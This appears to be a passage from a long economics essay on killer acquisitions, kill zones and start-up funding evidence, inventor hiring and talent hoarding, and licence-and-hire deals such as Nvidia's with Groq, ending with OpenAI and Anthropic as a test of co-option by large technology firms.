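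ROSS is now trying to return. In June 2026 its co-founder Andrew Arruda asked the legal technology company Clio to resume supplying new court decisions. ROSS used to buy them from Casemaker, whose data had since passed to Clio through three deals. Clio refused, and in October it asked a federal court to declare that it owes ROSS nothing. Clio argues that ROSS stopped paying in 2020 and then went silent for more than five years, while ROSS maintains that both sides had agreed to a pause. Clio isn't trying to prevent the relaunch, and ROSS may keep whatever rights it has to the older decisions. But a legal search engine without the last five years of case law would be hard to sell, and Clio, which could most easily supply the missing decisions, now owns a legal research business of its own.

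## Does the prospect of being bought create more innovation than it destroys?

When Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for Casetext, lawyers lost a cheaper research service, but people thinking of founding legal technology companies saw how much one could sell for. A purchase may end one project while the hope of a similar sale attracts funding for many others. The second effect is harder to see because nobody records which companies would not have been started without that hope.

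Forbidding founders to sell their projects to incumbents gives customers more products only if the ban deters a smaller share of projects than the incumbents would have shelved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that founders start ten projects because they may be able to sell them to an incumbent, which shelves two while the other eight reach customers. Under a ban, nobody shelves anything, but some founders may not start. If they still start nine projects, customers get one more product than they would without the ban. If they start eight, customers get the same number, and if they start seven, customers get one fewer.

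For drugs, that share seems to be much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found that 22% of the projects in their data were acquired, and they estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of those purchases were killer acquisitions. That is only 1.2% to 1.6% of all projects, so a ban on all drug acquisitions would leave fewer projects if it discouraged even 2% of projects from being started.

This count overstates the benefits of acquisitions, though. The founders who give up when they can't sell probably have the weakest projects, while incumbents pay most to stop the projects that threaten them. Customers may also be worse off with eight products than with seven if a monopolist sells all eight.

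### Start-ups that can't finish alone

Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino, in *Shelving or Developing?*, model a start-up that may be unable to finish its project without a buyer. It might lack managers, access to customers or, in the earlier version they described for VoxEU, money. The start-up knows whether it could finish alone, but the incumbent and the competition authority don't. In 1999, for example, the search company Excite passed up a chance to buy Google, partly because it was unsure whether Google could grow by itself.

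When an incumbent buys a start-up that could have finished its project alone, it removes a competitor. If the start-up couldn't have finished alone, the purchase helps the public if the incumbent completes the project, and does no harm if the incumbent shelves it, because the project would have failed anyway. The competition authority would like to allow only the second kind of purchase, and the price helps it tell the two apart. A start-up that can manage alone won't sell for less than it would earn by competing, while one that can't will accept almost any price.

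Take the incumbent from earlier sections, which earns 100 alone, 40 after entry and 110 with both products, and an entrant that would earn 40. If finishing costs 5, a start-up that can manage alone is worth 35. The incumbent can offer 35, which every start-up will accept, or almost nothing, which only those in need of a buyer will accept. If p is the chance that the start-up can manage alone, the high offer pays when

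110 − 5 − 35 > p × 40 + (1 − p) × (110 − 5),

or when p is above about 54%.

Suppose ten such start-ups appear in ten separate markets, and six of them can finish their projects alone. If the authority allows high-priced purchases, the incumbent in each market pays 35 for the start-up and finishes the project, so customers get ten new products but no competition. If the authority blocks those purchases, the incumbents offer almost nothing. Six start-ups refuse and compete, while the other four sell to incumbents that finish their projects. Customers still get ten products, and six now come from competitors. If finishing a project costs 15 instead, incumbents allowed to make high-priced purchases will pay 25 for each start-up and shelve all ten projects. If those purchases are blocked, customers get six products from the start-ups that can finish alone.

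Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that the authority should commit in advance to blocking high-priced purchases, including some that would help the public, unless the firms can prove other benefits. The commitment matters because it changes which start-ups incumbents try to buy.

The strict rule is less attractive once founders have to decide whether to start a project. If finishing a project costs 5, a founder who doesn't yet know whether the company could manage alone expects 35 if high-priced sales are legal, but only 60% of that, or 21, if they aren't. If starting costs 30, the rule prevents all ten projects. Fumagalli and colleagues recognise this trade-off when the incumbent would finish the project. But they point out that when the incumbent would shelve it, the public gains nothing from research done in the hope of a high price.

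Tesoriere (2025), in *Merger Policy and the Timing of Killer and Continuation Acquisitions*, considers an incumbent that can wait to learn whether an entrant is able to finish its project. In his model, purchases that end a project happen early and attract entrants without the resources to finish, while purchases that continue a project happen later and keep those entrants out. The hope of a sale can therefore attract start-ups whose projects the buyer will end.

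### What a ban does to the variety of research

A ban on buying rivals may also change how much research incumbents do. Letina and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each firm chooses only how much to spend on research. If the entrant would receive the whole gain from a sale, a ban cuts the chance that anyone innovates from about 14.6% to 11.8%. If the incumbent would receive the whole gain, a ban raises the chance from about 11.6% to 11.8%, because an incumbent that can't buy a successful entrant tries harder to beat it.

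When firms in the model can choose which approaches to try, the possible benefit of banning acquisitions disappears. An incumbent that can't buy the entrant has more reason to copy the entrant's approaches, in the hope of getting the patent first, but no more reason to try new ones.

Suppose that exactly one of ten possible approaches to a problem will work, and nobody knows which. If acquisitions are allowed, the entrant tries four approaches and the incumbent duplicates one of them. If acquisitions are banned, the entrant tries three and the incumbent duplicates two. The firms run five projects in both cases, so a government that looked only at research spending would see no change, but the chance of finding the right approach falls from 40% to 30%.

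The size of this loss depends on whether the entrant or the incumbent was trying the wider range of approaches. If launching a modest invention costs so much that the incumbent would shelve it, the entrant determines the variety, and a ban always reduces it. If launching is cheap, the incumbent may already be trying more approaches than the entrant, and a ban may add competition without reducing innovation. The case for a ban can therefore be clearest for purchases where the buyer would have used the invention. In this model, the prospect of killer acquisitions is what encourages extra research, even though those purchases look worse.

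When the model is extended so that more expensive approaches are more likely to produce a breakthrough, a ban can be especially damaging to breakthroughs. Callander and Matouschek, by contrast, expect a strict policy to make entrants bolder. The results differ partly because Callander and Matouschek assume entrants choose how far to move from the incumbent's product, while the first model assumes they choose how many routes to try towards an invention.

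### When users wait for the purchase

Both models treat a possible sale as a reward for the start-up. Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan (2020) argue in *Kill Zone* that the prospect of a sale can make the start-up less valuable. A kill zone is a market near a dominant firm's business that investors and founders supposedly avoid. Albert Wenger, a venture investor at Union Square Ventures, called the kill zone "a real thing".

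Their model concerns a new online platform that depends on outside developers for its apps. A developer who adapts an app for the new platform pays a cost once and benefits from the platform's better quality in each period. If an incumbent buys the platform, it will build the better technology into its own service, and every app will work there at no extra cost. A developer who expects a purchase soon therefore has little reason to adapt now. If q is the quality advantage per period, s is the cost of adapting and m is the number of periods by which a purchase is delayed, the developer adapts only if

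(1 + m) × q > s.

Suppose a new platform's quality advantage is 2 and developers' costs of adapting to it are spread evenly between 0 and 20. If the authority lets the incumbent buy the platform at once, 10% of developers adapt. If it delays the purchase by four periods, 50% do. Ordinary users go where the apps and other users are, so a platform with few apps attracts few users and is worth little as an independent company. The incumbent can then buy it cheaply, and investors who foresee the low price won't fund it.

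The incumbent in this model doesn't shelve any products or threaten anyone. A founder could avoid the problem by promising never to sell, but few people would believe the promise, since selling is more profitable. The argument holds only if users find it hard to switch and benefit from others using the same product. It may apply to social networks, but it hardly applies to medicines, since patients have no reason to wait for a larger company to buy a drug's maker before taking the drug.

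### Venture investment where takeovers are easier

Barnett's argument that sales of startups to large companies attract venture capital has some international support. *Venture Capital Investments, Merger Activity, and Competition Laws around the World* (Phillips and Zhdanov, 2024) found that venture investment in 45 countries from 1985 to 2018 tended to be higher after periods with more mergers. But this could be because a promising industry attracts buyers first and investors soon after.

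Changes in the law give a better test. In a 2017 version of the study, Phillips and Zhdanov found that venture activity rose after countries made takeovers easier and fell after American states made them harder. But these laws affected many kinds of takeover, so the results are weak evidence about a rule aimed only at the dominant firm in a start-up's market. Under such a rule, the start-up may still benefit from having many other possible buyers.

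In *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023), the economist Wentian Zhang found that after the US Department of Justice closed several antitrust field offices in 2013, venture investment in nearby start-ups fell. Those start-ups also became less likely to reach a successful exit and did worse at innovation. Start-ups in concentrated industries accounted for most of the decline. If weaker enforcement had mainly made start-ups easier to sell, investment should have risen. But antitrust enforcement also covers price-fixing and attempts to shut out competitors, so Zhang's result may have little to do with acquisitions. It suggests that investors care about whether a start-up can survive in its market as well as whether it can be sold.

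### After Google or Facebook buys

Zingales and colleagues looked for a kill zone around the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. They used a commercial database to find start-ups whose business descriptions resembled those of each acquired company, and tracked early-stage investment in them from three years before the purchase to three years after. They measured this investment as a share of all early-stage investment in software to allow for booms and slumps.

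That share averaged 2.1% and fell by almost a percentage point, or 46%, after a purchase. One harmless explanation is that the similar start-ups had hoped to be bought themselves and had just lost their likely buyer. Zingales and colleagues therefore left out the closest matches and still found a large fall.

They also compared the nine deals with 178 large purchases by other software buyers. Chicago Booth, the business school where Rajan and Zingales work, reported that investment grew by more than 40% after those purchases. But in the regressions in the 2021 version, investment also fell after other companies' purchases, by about a third as much as after Google's and Facebook's.

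Nine deals is a small sample, and investment in similar start-ups was already falling before the deals. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the year the number of early investments in social media peaked. Large companies may buy the leading start-up just as a field matures, when investors would be moving on anyway. Zingales and colleagues wrote that it would be "premature" to base antitrust policy on their model and limited evidence.

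Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) present the main challenge to the kill zone theory in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*. They matched 2,023 American start-ups bought between 2014 and 2016 with start-ups of similar age and funding that stayed independent. They then grouped each start-up with others that had similar descriptions to form a small business area, and excluded comparison areas too close to a purchase. This left 750 areas with a purchase and 1,825 without.

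In the six years after a company was bought, venture investment in its area roughly tripled relative to areas without a purchase. Jin and colleagues think investors take a purchase as a sign that a market is promising. They found no significant difference when the buyer was Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft.

The tripling is less certain than it sounds. Before the purchases, the areas where they occurred had attracted an average of $34.5 million in investment, against $12.3 million in the comparison areas, so investment in them may have grown differently anyway, although Jin and colleagues adjust for this. The typical comparison area had received nothing, and a percentage change is hard to interpret when many areas start from zero. Jin and colleagues also left out seed funding, the earliest money a start-up raises, where a reluctance to enter might appear first.

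The finding on the five giants is weaker still. In related work, Jin and colleagues found that these companies made only 1.42% of technology acquisitions from 2010 to 2020. At that rate, they would have made about eleven of the 750 purchases, only slightly more than the nine in *Kill Zone*. With so few purchases, a real difference could easily go undetected.

*Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups*, published by the Finnish research institute ETLA, supports the idea of a kill zone using a larger sample, which covers 742 product markets in the United States and Europe from 2003 to 2021. After a large American technology company bought a firm in a market, fewer start-ups entered that market and venture funding fell. The studies define markets differently, which probably explains part of their disagreement. A purchase could attract money to the wider field while driving it away from the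 buyer's closest competitors.

Technology companies have paid for some of the research on this question. Facebook funded a 2018 report that found no harm to venture capital. The researcher Ian Hathaway disputed the report, and *Kills Zones And Venture Funding*, an investor's post on AVC, found the evidence on both sides inconclusive. Like Barnett, the trade association CCIA relies on the growth of total venture investment, which doesn't show where the money went.

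Jin and colleagues received funding from their universities and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. They disclose that Jin worked full-time at Amazon from 2019 to 2020 and that Jin and Wagman have consulted for a few of the companies their paper covers. These ties don't make their results wrong, and their method is more careful than a comparison of totals.

No country has banned start-up acquisitions, so neither side has measured what a ban would do. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate by Eisfeld, based on a model of firms' behaviour, that a ban would reduce entry into business software by 8% to 20%. By the count at the start of this section, such a ban would save more projects than it prevented only if buyers shelved more than that share of all projects.

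### When smaller mergers went unreported

In December 2000, Congress raised the American merger notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million, starting in 2001. *Antitrust Deregulation Is Undermining Innovation* (Morzenti, 2023) reports that notifications fell by 70% between 2000 and 2002. Researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment because it exempted mergers of a certain size from review while larger ones were still reviewed.

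Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* that firms made about 300 more unreported mergers with competitors each year once they no longer had to report smaller deals. This suggests that the duty to report had been deterring such mergers. It doesn't show that the extra mergers harmed anyone, as Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*.

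Morzenti partly answers the objection by counting patents. Unreported mergers between competitors led to 30% less innovation than mergers that firms still had to report. The effects differed between pharmaceuticals and technology, the two industries where the change in reporting rules mattered most. In pharmaceuticals, mergers between competitors reduced innovation and other mergers had little effect, which fits the evidence that drug companies that buy others drop overlapping projects. In technology, the change did less harm because fewer mergers joined direct competitors, and mergers between firms in different markets tended to increase innovation.

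*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) tracks the same threshold increase over two decades by comparing industries more and less exposed to it. Afterward, recorded acquisitions shifted toward larger deals, deals within one industry and deals by repeat buyers. Goods and service industries reacted very differently, so a single figure for the whole economy would be misleading.

These studies cover only one side of the trade-off. Patents filed after a merger can show how the merging firms' research changed, but not how many founders started companies because selling had become easier. Patents are also an imperfect measure of the products customers receive.

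### Rules for buying start-ups

Lowering the notification threshold is the least drastic response, because it lets the authority see a deal without forbidding it. In 2026 the basic American threshold is $133.9 million, according to PolicyRisk's *HSR Act* (2026). Many countries base their thresholds on the firms' sales instead, so they miss expensive start-ups with almost no sales. Germany and Austria have added a test based on the price of the deal. According to ICLE, a think tank that commented on the plan, France's competition authority has consulted on ways to review harmful mergers below its thresholds.

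Reporting adds cost and delay for founders, but most reported deals go ahead. In the 2020 US fiscal year, authorities investigated only about 8.4% of reported deals valued at up to $50 million above the threshold, according to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*. The evidence from 2001 supports lower thresholds most strongly for mergers between competitors. Firms can still price deals just under any threshold, as some drug buyers seem to have done.

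A ban limited to overlapping purchases by dominant firms would remove more of the harm. Only 23% of the acquired drug projects overlapped with the buyer's own, so such a ban would allow most sales while covering every killer acquisition in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. It should discourage far fewer founders than a general ban. Some founders would still lose their best offer. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, raised this objection to an American bill aimed at the largest platforms.

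A presumption against the deal, like the one Lemley and Wansley propose, gives a start-up a better chance of being sold when its only capable buyer is a competitor. World Commerce Review's *Updating the EU Merger Guidelines* similarly argues that merging firms in Europe should sometimes have to prove that a deal is harmless. The European Commission now has to prove harm.

Fumagalli and colleagues would apply the presumption when the purchase price is high. They tested this on purchases by the five technology giants, comparing each price with the stock market value of similar companies, adjusted for revenue or staff. The test flagged 30 of the 34 deals with enough information, including Instagram, WhatsApp and YouTube. That is too many to help an authority choose which to investigate, though they chose the cut-off arbitrarily and recommend trying others. A young company's price may also be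 high relative to its revenue simply because buyers expect it to grow, and competing bidders can push up the price of a start-up that does need a buyer.

In *Startup acquisitions and merger policy*, Teh and Wang argue for a more lenient presumption, under which authorities would suspect a killer acquisition only if the buyer has less incentive than the start-up to develop the product and is no better at developing it. This would miss some real cases, since an incumbent that is better at development may still gain too little from a new product to finish it. They also argue that approving some harmful deals could be worthwhile if it drew start-ups into a neglected market, such as web search. An authority would struggle to apply this idea, because courts ask whether the deal in front of them reduces competition. The article came out of a research collaboration with Amazon, though Teh and Wang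 say the views are their own.

Authorities could instead allow the purchase but forbid the buyer to end the project. In Letina and colleagues' model, this saves some inventions but makes start-ups less valuable to incumbents that would have shelved their projects, so firms try fewer approaches. Zingales and colleagues would rather authorities made platforms work with one another, so that people can join a new service without losing contact with users of the old one. That would help a start-up whether or not anyone could buy it.

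Letina and colleagues also find that cheaper stock market listings, for instance through lower taxes, would encourage innovation, because a start-up would earn more by staying independent. Such a policy would have to counter a long trend. Fumagalli and colleagues note that venture-backed start-ups have turned from listings to acquisitions since the mid-1990s.

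## Does hiring inventors keep their ideas off the market?

An incumbent that can't buy a start-up, or wants to avoid a regulator's review of the purchase, can hire the start-up's inventors instead. American inventors who join large, old firms earn more than similar inventors who join young ones, and they file slightly fewer patents. This could be because some large firms hire inventors to keep their ideas unused, or because people who want a secure, well-paid job tend to choose large firms. AI companies now hire whole teams from start-ups and license the start-ups' technology in the same deal. In the largest of these deals, the buyer is clearly using what it paid for, but its customers probably have one fewer competitor to turn to.

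### Paying an inventor not to compete

In *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) model an incumbent that faces one possible entrant. The entrant employs an inventor with an idea for a better product, and if it launches that product, the incumbent loses its whole market.

Suppose the incumbent earns 100. The better product would earn 120 but costs 30 to bring to market, so the entrant would gain 90. If the incumbent hires the inventor, it won't use the idea, because it would spend 30 to earn only 20 more. But it still wants the inventor, because it will earn nothing if the entrant hires them. The entrant can offer a salary of up to 90 and the incumbent can offer up to 100, so the incumbent hires the inventor.

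The salary depends on how well each side bargains. Let I be what the incumbent earns from the old product, E what the entrant would earn from the new one after costs, and γ the firm's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. The incumbent then pays

(1 − γ) × I + γ × E.

With equal bargaining power, the inventor gets 95 and the incumbent keeps 5. If the incumbent had never met the inventor, the entrant would have paid only 45, half its gain. The model therefore predicts that inventors earn more at incumbents and that fewer of their ideas reach the market. This happens only when launching costs between 20 and 120. Below 20, the incumbent would use the idea, and above 120, the entrant wouldn't use it either.

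This works like a killer acquisition, except that the incumbent pays a salary instead of a purchase price, which gives it less control over the idea. The model has only one period, so the inventor can't leave. A real employee can quit after a year and take what she knows to a competitor, unless her contract prevents it. The incumbent would have to keep paying her, and if it pays 95 out of 100 to one inventor, it can't afford a second.

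### What happened to 760,000 inventors

To test the model, Akcigit and Goldschlag linked American patents to job records for about 760,000 inventors from 2000 to 2016. They defined an incumbent as a firm more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, and a young firm as one no more than five years old. The share of inventors working for incumbents rose from about 49% to 57% over the period.

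Akcigit and Goldschlag then paired inventors who had changed jobs in the same quarter and sector, one joining an incumbent and the other a young firm. The two had to have similar patent records in each of the previous four years, or similar earnings when comparing pay. If several people fitted, they chose the one closest in age and past record. They followed each pair for four years after the year of the move.

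| Outcome after the move | Hired by an incumbent, compared with a young firm |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Patent applications | 6% lower |
| Citations received | 11.9% lower |
| Citations per application | 11.3% lower |
| Share of citations that go to the employer's own patents | 37.7% higher |

They put the loss of inventive output at 6% to 11%. The last row suggests that inventors at incumbents also do more work that builds on what the firm already has, which fits firms redirecting inventors' work at least as well as it fits firms suppressing it.

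Inventors patented less after they moved, whether they joined incumbents or young firms. They had averaged about 0.6 applications a year before the move, and that fell by about 0.16 for those who joined incumbents and about 0.13 for those who joined young firms. Most of the fall therefore had nothing to do with incumbents. It probably occurred because the sample includes only people who had patented recently, some of whom were coming off an unusually productive few years. If the extra fall among those who joined incumbents came entirely from people who were hired and left idle, they would make up only about one in thirteen of the incumbents' hires.

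Patents are also an awkward measure for this theory. The model predicts that the incumbent won't use the idea, but an incumbent that wanted to keep it from competitors would have good reason to patent it. The study could therefore miss inventors whose ideas ended up in sleeping patents, and count as a loss those who moved to useful work that firms don't usually patent.

Akcigit and Goldschlag tested some harmless explanations for why inventors patent less at large firms. Moving into management doesn't seem to be the reason, since inventors at young firms are more likely to be managers (31%, against 23% at incumbents). The results were similar for inventors who stayed with the firm that hired them and for older and younger inventors. Inventors who joined incumbents were also slightly less likely to start patenting in an unfamiliar field, so they probably weren't slowed by learning a new subject.

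None of this shows what the same person would have invented elsewhere, and Akcigit and Goldschlag don't claim that their estimates are causal. Suppose two engineers have identical patent records. One joins a start-up to develop her half-finished invention. The other has just had a child and joins a large manufacturer for the regular hours. The second engineer will probably file fewer patents over the next four years, but he might have done so anywhere. Choo (2026), in *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, adds that the alternative employer might have lacked the equipment or money for the same work.

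The pay gap is weak evidence too, because large firms tend to pay most kinds of workers more, and young firms often pay partly in shares. A better test would be whether the gap is larger when the inventor's work threatens something the incumbent sells. Cunningham and colleagues made that comparison for drugs, but Akcigit and Goldschlag did not for inventors. Their study is good evidence that inventors produce somewhat less after joining large firms, but only weak evidence that the firms intended this.

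### Hiring people so that competitors can't

Talent hoarding means hiring or keeping skilled people partly to stop other firms from employing them. A firm can hoard people who have no threatening ideas and don't come from a competitor.

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, model two competing firms and a start-up in an unrelated market. Either firm can buy the start-up, close it and employ its staff, but the staff may suit one firm better than the other. Suppose each firm earns 100 and the start-up earns 10. If the staff suit the firm that buys the start-up, that firm would earn 130 and reduce its competitor's profit to 70. If they suit it badly, it would earn only 105.

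Now suppose that the first firm to find the start-up is a poor match for its staff. Buying the start-up for 10 would leave the firm with 95. Waiting would leave it with 70 if its competitor is a good match for the staff and 100 if not, an average of 85 if the two are equally likely. So the firm buys the start-up. The start-up's product disappears, and its engineers do less valuable work than before.

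A firm that pre-emptively buys a patent can license it to someone who would make better use of it, but it can't do the same with its employees. Benkert and colleagues point out that hoarding people can therefore be more harmful than hoarding technology.

A ban on buying start-ups for their staff would not always help. If few firms suit the staff well, a badly suited firm has little fear of losing them to a better-suited rival and won't pay to hoard them. If most firms suit them well, most purchases put the engineers to good use. A ban helps most between these extremes, when many firms are badly suited but still worry that a rival will hire the staff. Hoarding is also less likely when firms bid at the same time, when the start-up bargains well, or when there are many competitors. The theory therefore applies best to small, obscure teams that one firm discovers early, and less well to a famous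 AI laboratory that every large company has been watching.

Hiring can also hurt entrants by making research more expensive, which Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) call defensive hiring in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*. Suppose one researcher has a 10% chance of producing an invention that would earn an entrant 200. The entrant can pay that researcher up to 20 without expecting a loss. If the incumbent hires so many researchers that the going salary rises to 25, the entrant stays out, even if all the incumbent's researchers are working hard.

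Hiring inventors to keep their ideas off the market works only if higher pay attracts few new researchers. Using American patent data from 1970 to 2019, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that when the value of patents in a field rises by 1%, the number of inventors there rises by only 0.14%. They also find that in industries where incumbents spend more on research, fewer new firms appear, incumbents last longer and productivity grows more slowly. These patterns are stronger where researchers are harder to attract, as the theory predicts. But many of the same patterns might appear in an industry that is getting harder to enter for other reasons, such as the cost of its factories.

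A 2025 paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian comes closer to observing hoarding. After a change in the law weakened software patents, the affected firms' monthly net hiring of skilled staff rose by 0.31 percentage points, mostly because fewer people left. Wu and Qian argue that large firms sometimes keep researchers "on the bench" so that challengers can't hire them. *Gotta Catch ’Em All?*, an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, objects that the data show only that people stayed, and that the idle researchers and lost inventions are results of the paper's model. I think it's also plausible that firms that can no longer rely on patents simply have more reason to keep the people who know their secrets.

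The clearest examples of hoarding come from AI companies, which have reportedly paid leading scientists to do nothing for a year rather than join a competitor, an arrangement known as garden leave. This only delays an idea, since the scientist can work elsewhere after the year ends.

Some researchers are misplaced for reasons unrelated to competitors. The American Economic Association's *When managers try to keep their best workers* (2026) describes economist Ingrid Haegele's study of a European manufacturer with more than 200,000 employees, where 75% of managers admitted to holding on to good staff who might have moved to another department. Those managers were protecting their own teams' results. Employees can also take ideas out of a large firm. Choo cites research by Babina and Howell, which found that corporate research contributes to new companies that employees later start.

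*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the leading AI firms are hiring a growing share of the people who change jobs. But these firms have trouble keeping top researchers, who continue to move between the leading laboratories despite enormous pay, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). This movement makes it hard for any one company to keep an idea to itself. It helps small start-ups less, because they may still lose their researchers to large companies.

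### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the AI start-up Inflection about $650 million for access to its models and hired most of its staff, but didn't buy the company. This is called a licence-and-hire deal, or a reverse acquihire. The larger firm licenses the start-up's technology and hires the people it wants under separate contracts. The start-up keeps its name, its remaining staff and the licence fee, which it can pass on to its investors.

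A large company may prefer hiring a startup's staff to a merger because it wants only the people, or because it wants to avoid reporting the deal and waiting for approval. Amazon made this kind of deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google did with Character.AI that August. In July 2025 Google agreed to a $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant, and another company bought what was left. These deals suggest that large companies see some advantage in not buying the whole business, but it's unclear whether that advantage is speed, cost or the lack of a merger review.

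According to an article on ProMarket, a frontier AI start-up's ability to compete depends mostly on its team, so a company that hires the team has absorbed a competitor, however the contracts describe the deal. This argument is more convincing for a start-up whose models will be out of date within a year than for one with a large customer base or a factory.

### Nvidia and Groq

Nvidia controls about 90% of the market for high-end data centre GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run most advanced AI models. Groq designed a different kind of chip, specialised for inference (running a model after it has been trained). Groq advertised its chips as up to ten times more energy-efficient than GPUs for running large language models. Nvidia faces more competition in inference than in training, and Groq was one of its more credible challengers there.

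On December 24, 2025, Nvidia and Groq announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other important employees moved to Nvidia. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal put the price at $20 billion in a letter to Nvidia (Senator Warren's office, 2026), while Reuters gives $17 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that the smaller figure might cover only the licence and the larger one also the hiring, but nobody has confirmed this.

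Nvidia did not shelve the technology. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees that it planned to build Groq's processors into its own products. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, an inference system based on Groq's design, and by August 24 the system was in full production (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Groq's name also survived, unlike the names of most AI start-ups that large technology companies bought in earlier years.

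The model of killer acquisitions predicts this, because Groq's chips were already on sale. Nvidia also has factories under contract, a sales force and waiting customers, so it can probably put the design in more data centres than Groq could have alone.

The evidence suggests, however, that the deal reduced competition. OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips as a more efficient alternative to Nvidia's for some tasks. According to the senators' letter, its talks with Groq ended after the deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. Customers could previously use Groq's design to avoid buying from Nvidia, which now sells that design as part of its own range. The invention reached the market, but in a form that supports Nvidia's business, which is what Lemley and Wansley mean by co-option.

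Groq still exists, and other firms can in principle license its technology too. But the senators argue that the licence is worth much less to those firms without the engineers who would have improved the technology. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild around its remaining staff and business. Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that Groq also plans to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which would make it a customer of a company it was competing with for chip sales.

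Another owner probably would not have developed the technology faster, given that Nvidia had a system in full production eight months after the deal. But another owner would have had more reason to sell it cheaply to customers who wanted to stop buying GPUs. Customers therefore probably missed out on lower prices and a second line of development, but not on the invention itself.

### What the authorities have done

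American senators first complained about these deals in July 2024. In February 2026 they wrote again to the FTC and the Justice Department, calling the deals de facto mergers and asking the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had announced on January 16 that his agency would examine such hiring deals. Earlier inquiries had covered Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI.

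In September 2026 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department had opened the inquiry soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. According to a Reuters summary by Carlos Méndez, the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal.

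The department could use a federal rule that requires the agencies to disregard any device firms use to avoid reporting a merger, and to judge the substance of the deal instead. But it would be hard to show that a non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers amount to a merger in substance. The Next Web points out that antitrust law generally depends on whether control of a company has changed hands, and Nvidia doesn't control Groq.

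Even a successful case might come too late to restore competition, because a court could cancel a licence but couldn't make Groq's engineers return. Alexandros Kazimirov compared the Inflection, Adept and Character.AI deals in a working paper for the American Antitrust Institute. He concluded that their structure can protect the buyer even when harm is likely, because the agencies can't ask a court to stop people from changing jobs.

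Britain's competition authority went further and treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, as Benkert and colleagues note, although it didn't block the deal. The European Union's rules may not cover such deals, because neither a licence nor a round of hiring clearly counts as a merger.

In October 2026 some of Groq's former engineers sued its board, alleging that it had handed Nvidia both the technology and the team while keeping billions of dollars from other shareholders. They have not yet proved this. The dispute matters for the argument that selling to a large company rewards people for starting new ones. In an ordinary acquisition the buyer pays for the shares, but in a licence-and-hire deal the money goes to the company and to the people the buyer hires. An early employee who is neither hired nor paid out could therefore get much less than she expected.

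### The companies' defence

In response to the inquiry, an Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) described the deal as the American system "working as designed to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". The new product supports the claim about innovation, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid a review.

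A more general defence is that the purpose of these deals is to hire people. *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* argues that they come from intense competition for scarce talent and usually look more like employment contracts than acquisitions. Engineers should be free to take a better job, and a rule that made it risky to hire several people from one start-up could hurt the engineers most.

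This is a good argument against restricting hiring, but a weaker one against reviewing deals in which a dominant firm also pays billions for a direct competitor's technology. Ordinary hiring rarely involves a payment of that size to the previous employer. Nvidia has since agreed to pay another AI start-up, Poolside, $6 billion to license its system for building models, and hired 109 of its staff.

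### OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of co-option

OpenAI and Anthropic are a test of Lemley and Wansley's claim that no newcomer had threatened the five technology giants in twenty years. If the giants' investments had co-opted the two companies, we might expect both to have stayed small or to work mainly for their investors.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stayed small. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, November 2026). OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year in revenue at the end of November (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, December 2026). Both companies sell chatbots and coding tools that compete directly with Google's and Microsoft's. They are still much smaller than any of the five and haven't displaced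 one, but it would be hard to argue now that no newcomer threatens the five.

Large investors also helped make OpenAI and Anthropic a threat. Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon did the same for Anthropic. An incumbent that wanted to keep these companies harmless would be unlikely to fund their growth, unless it expected more control over them than it got.

But both companies depend on large firms for computing power. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Much of what AI developers spend on computing goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services, and to Nvidia for chips. FTC staff warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could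 lock in the dominance of large technology firms.

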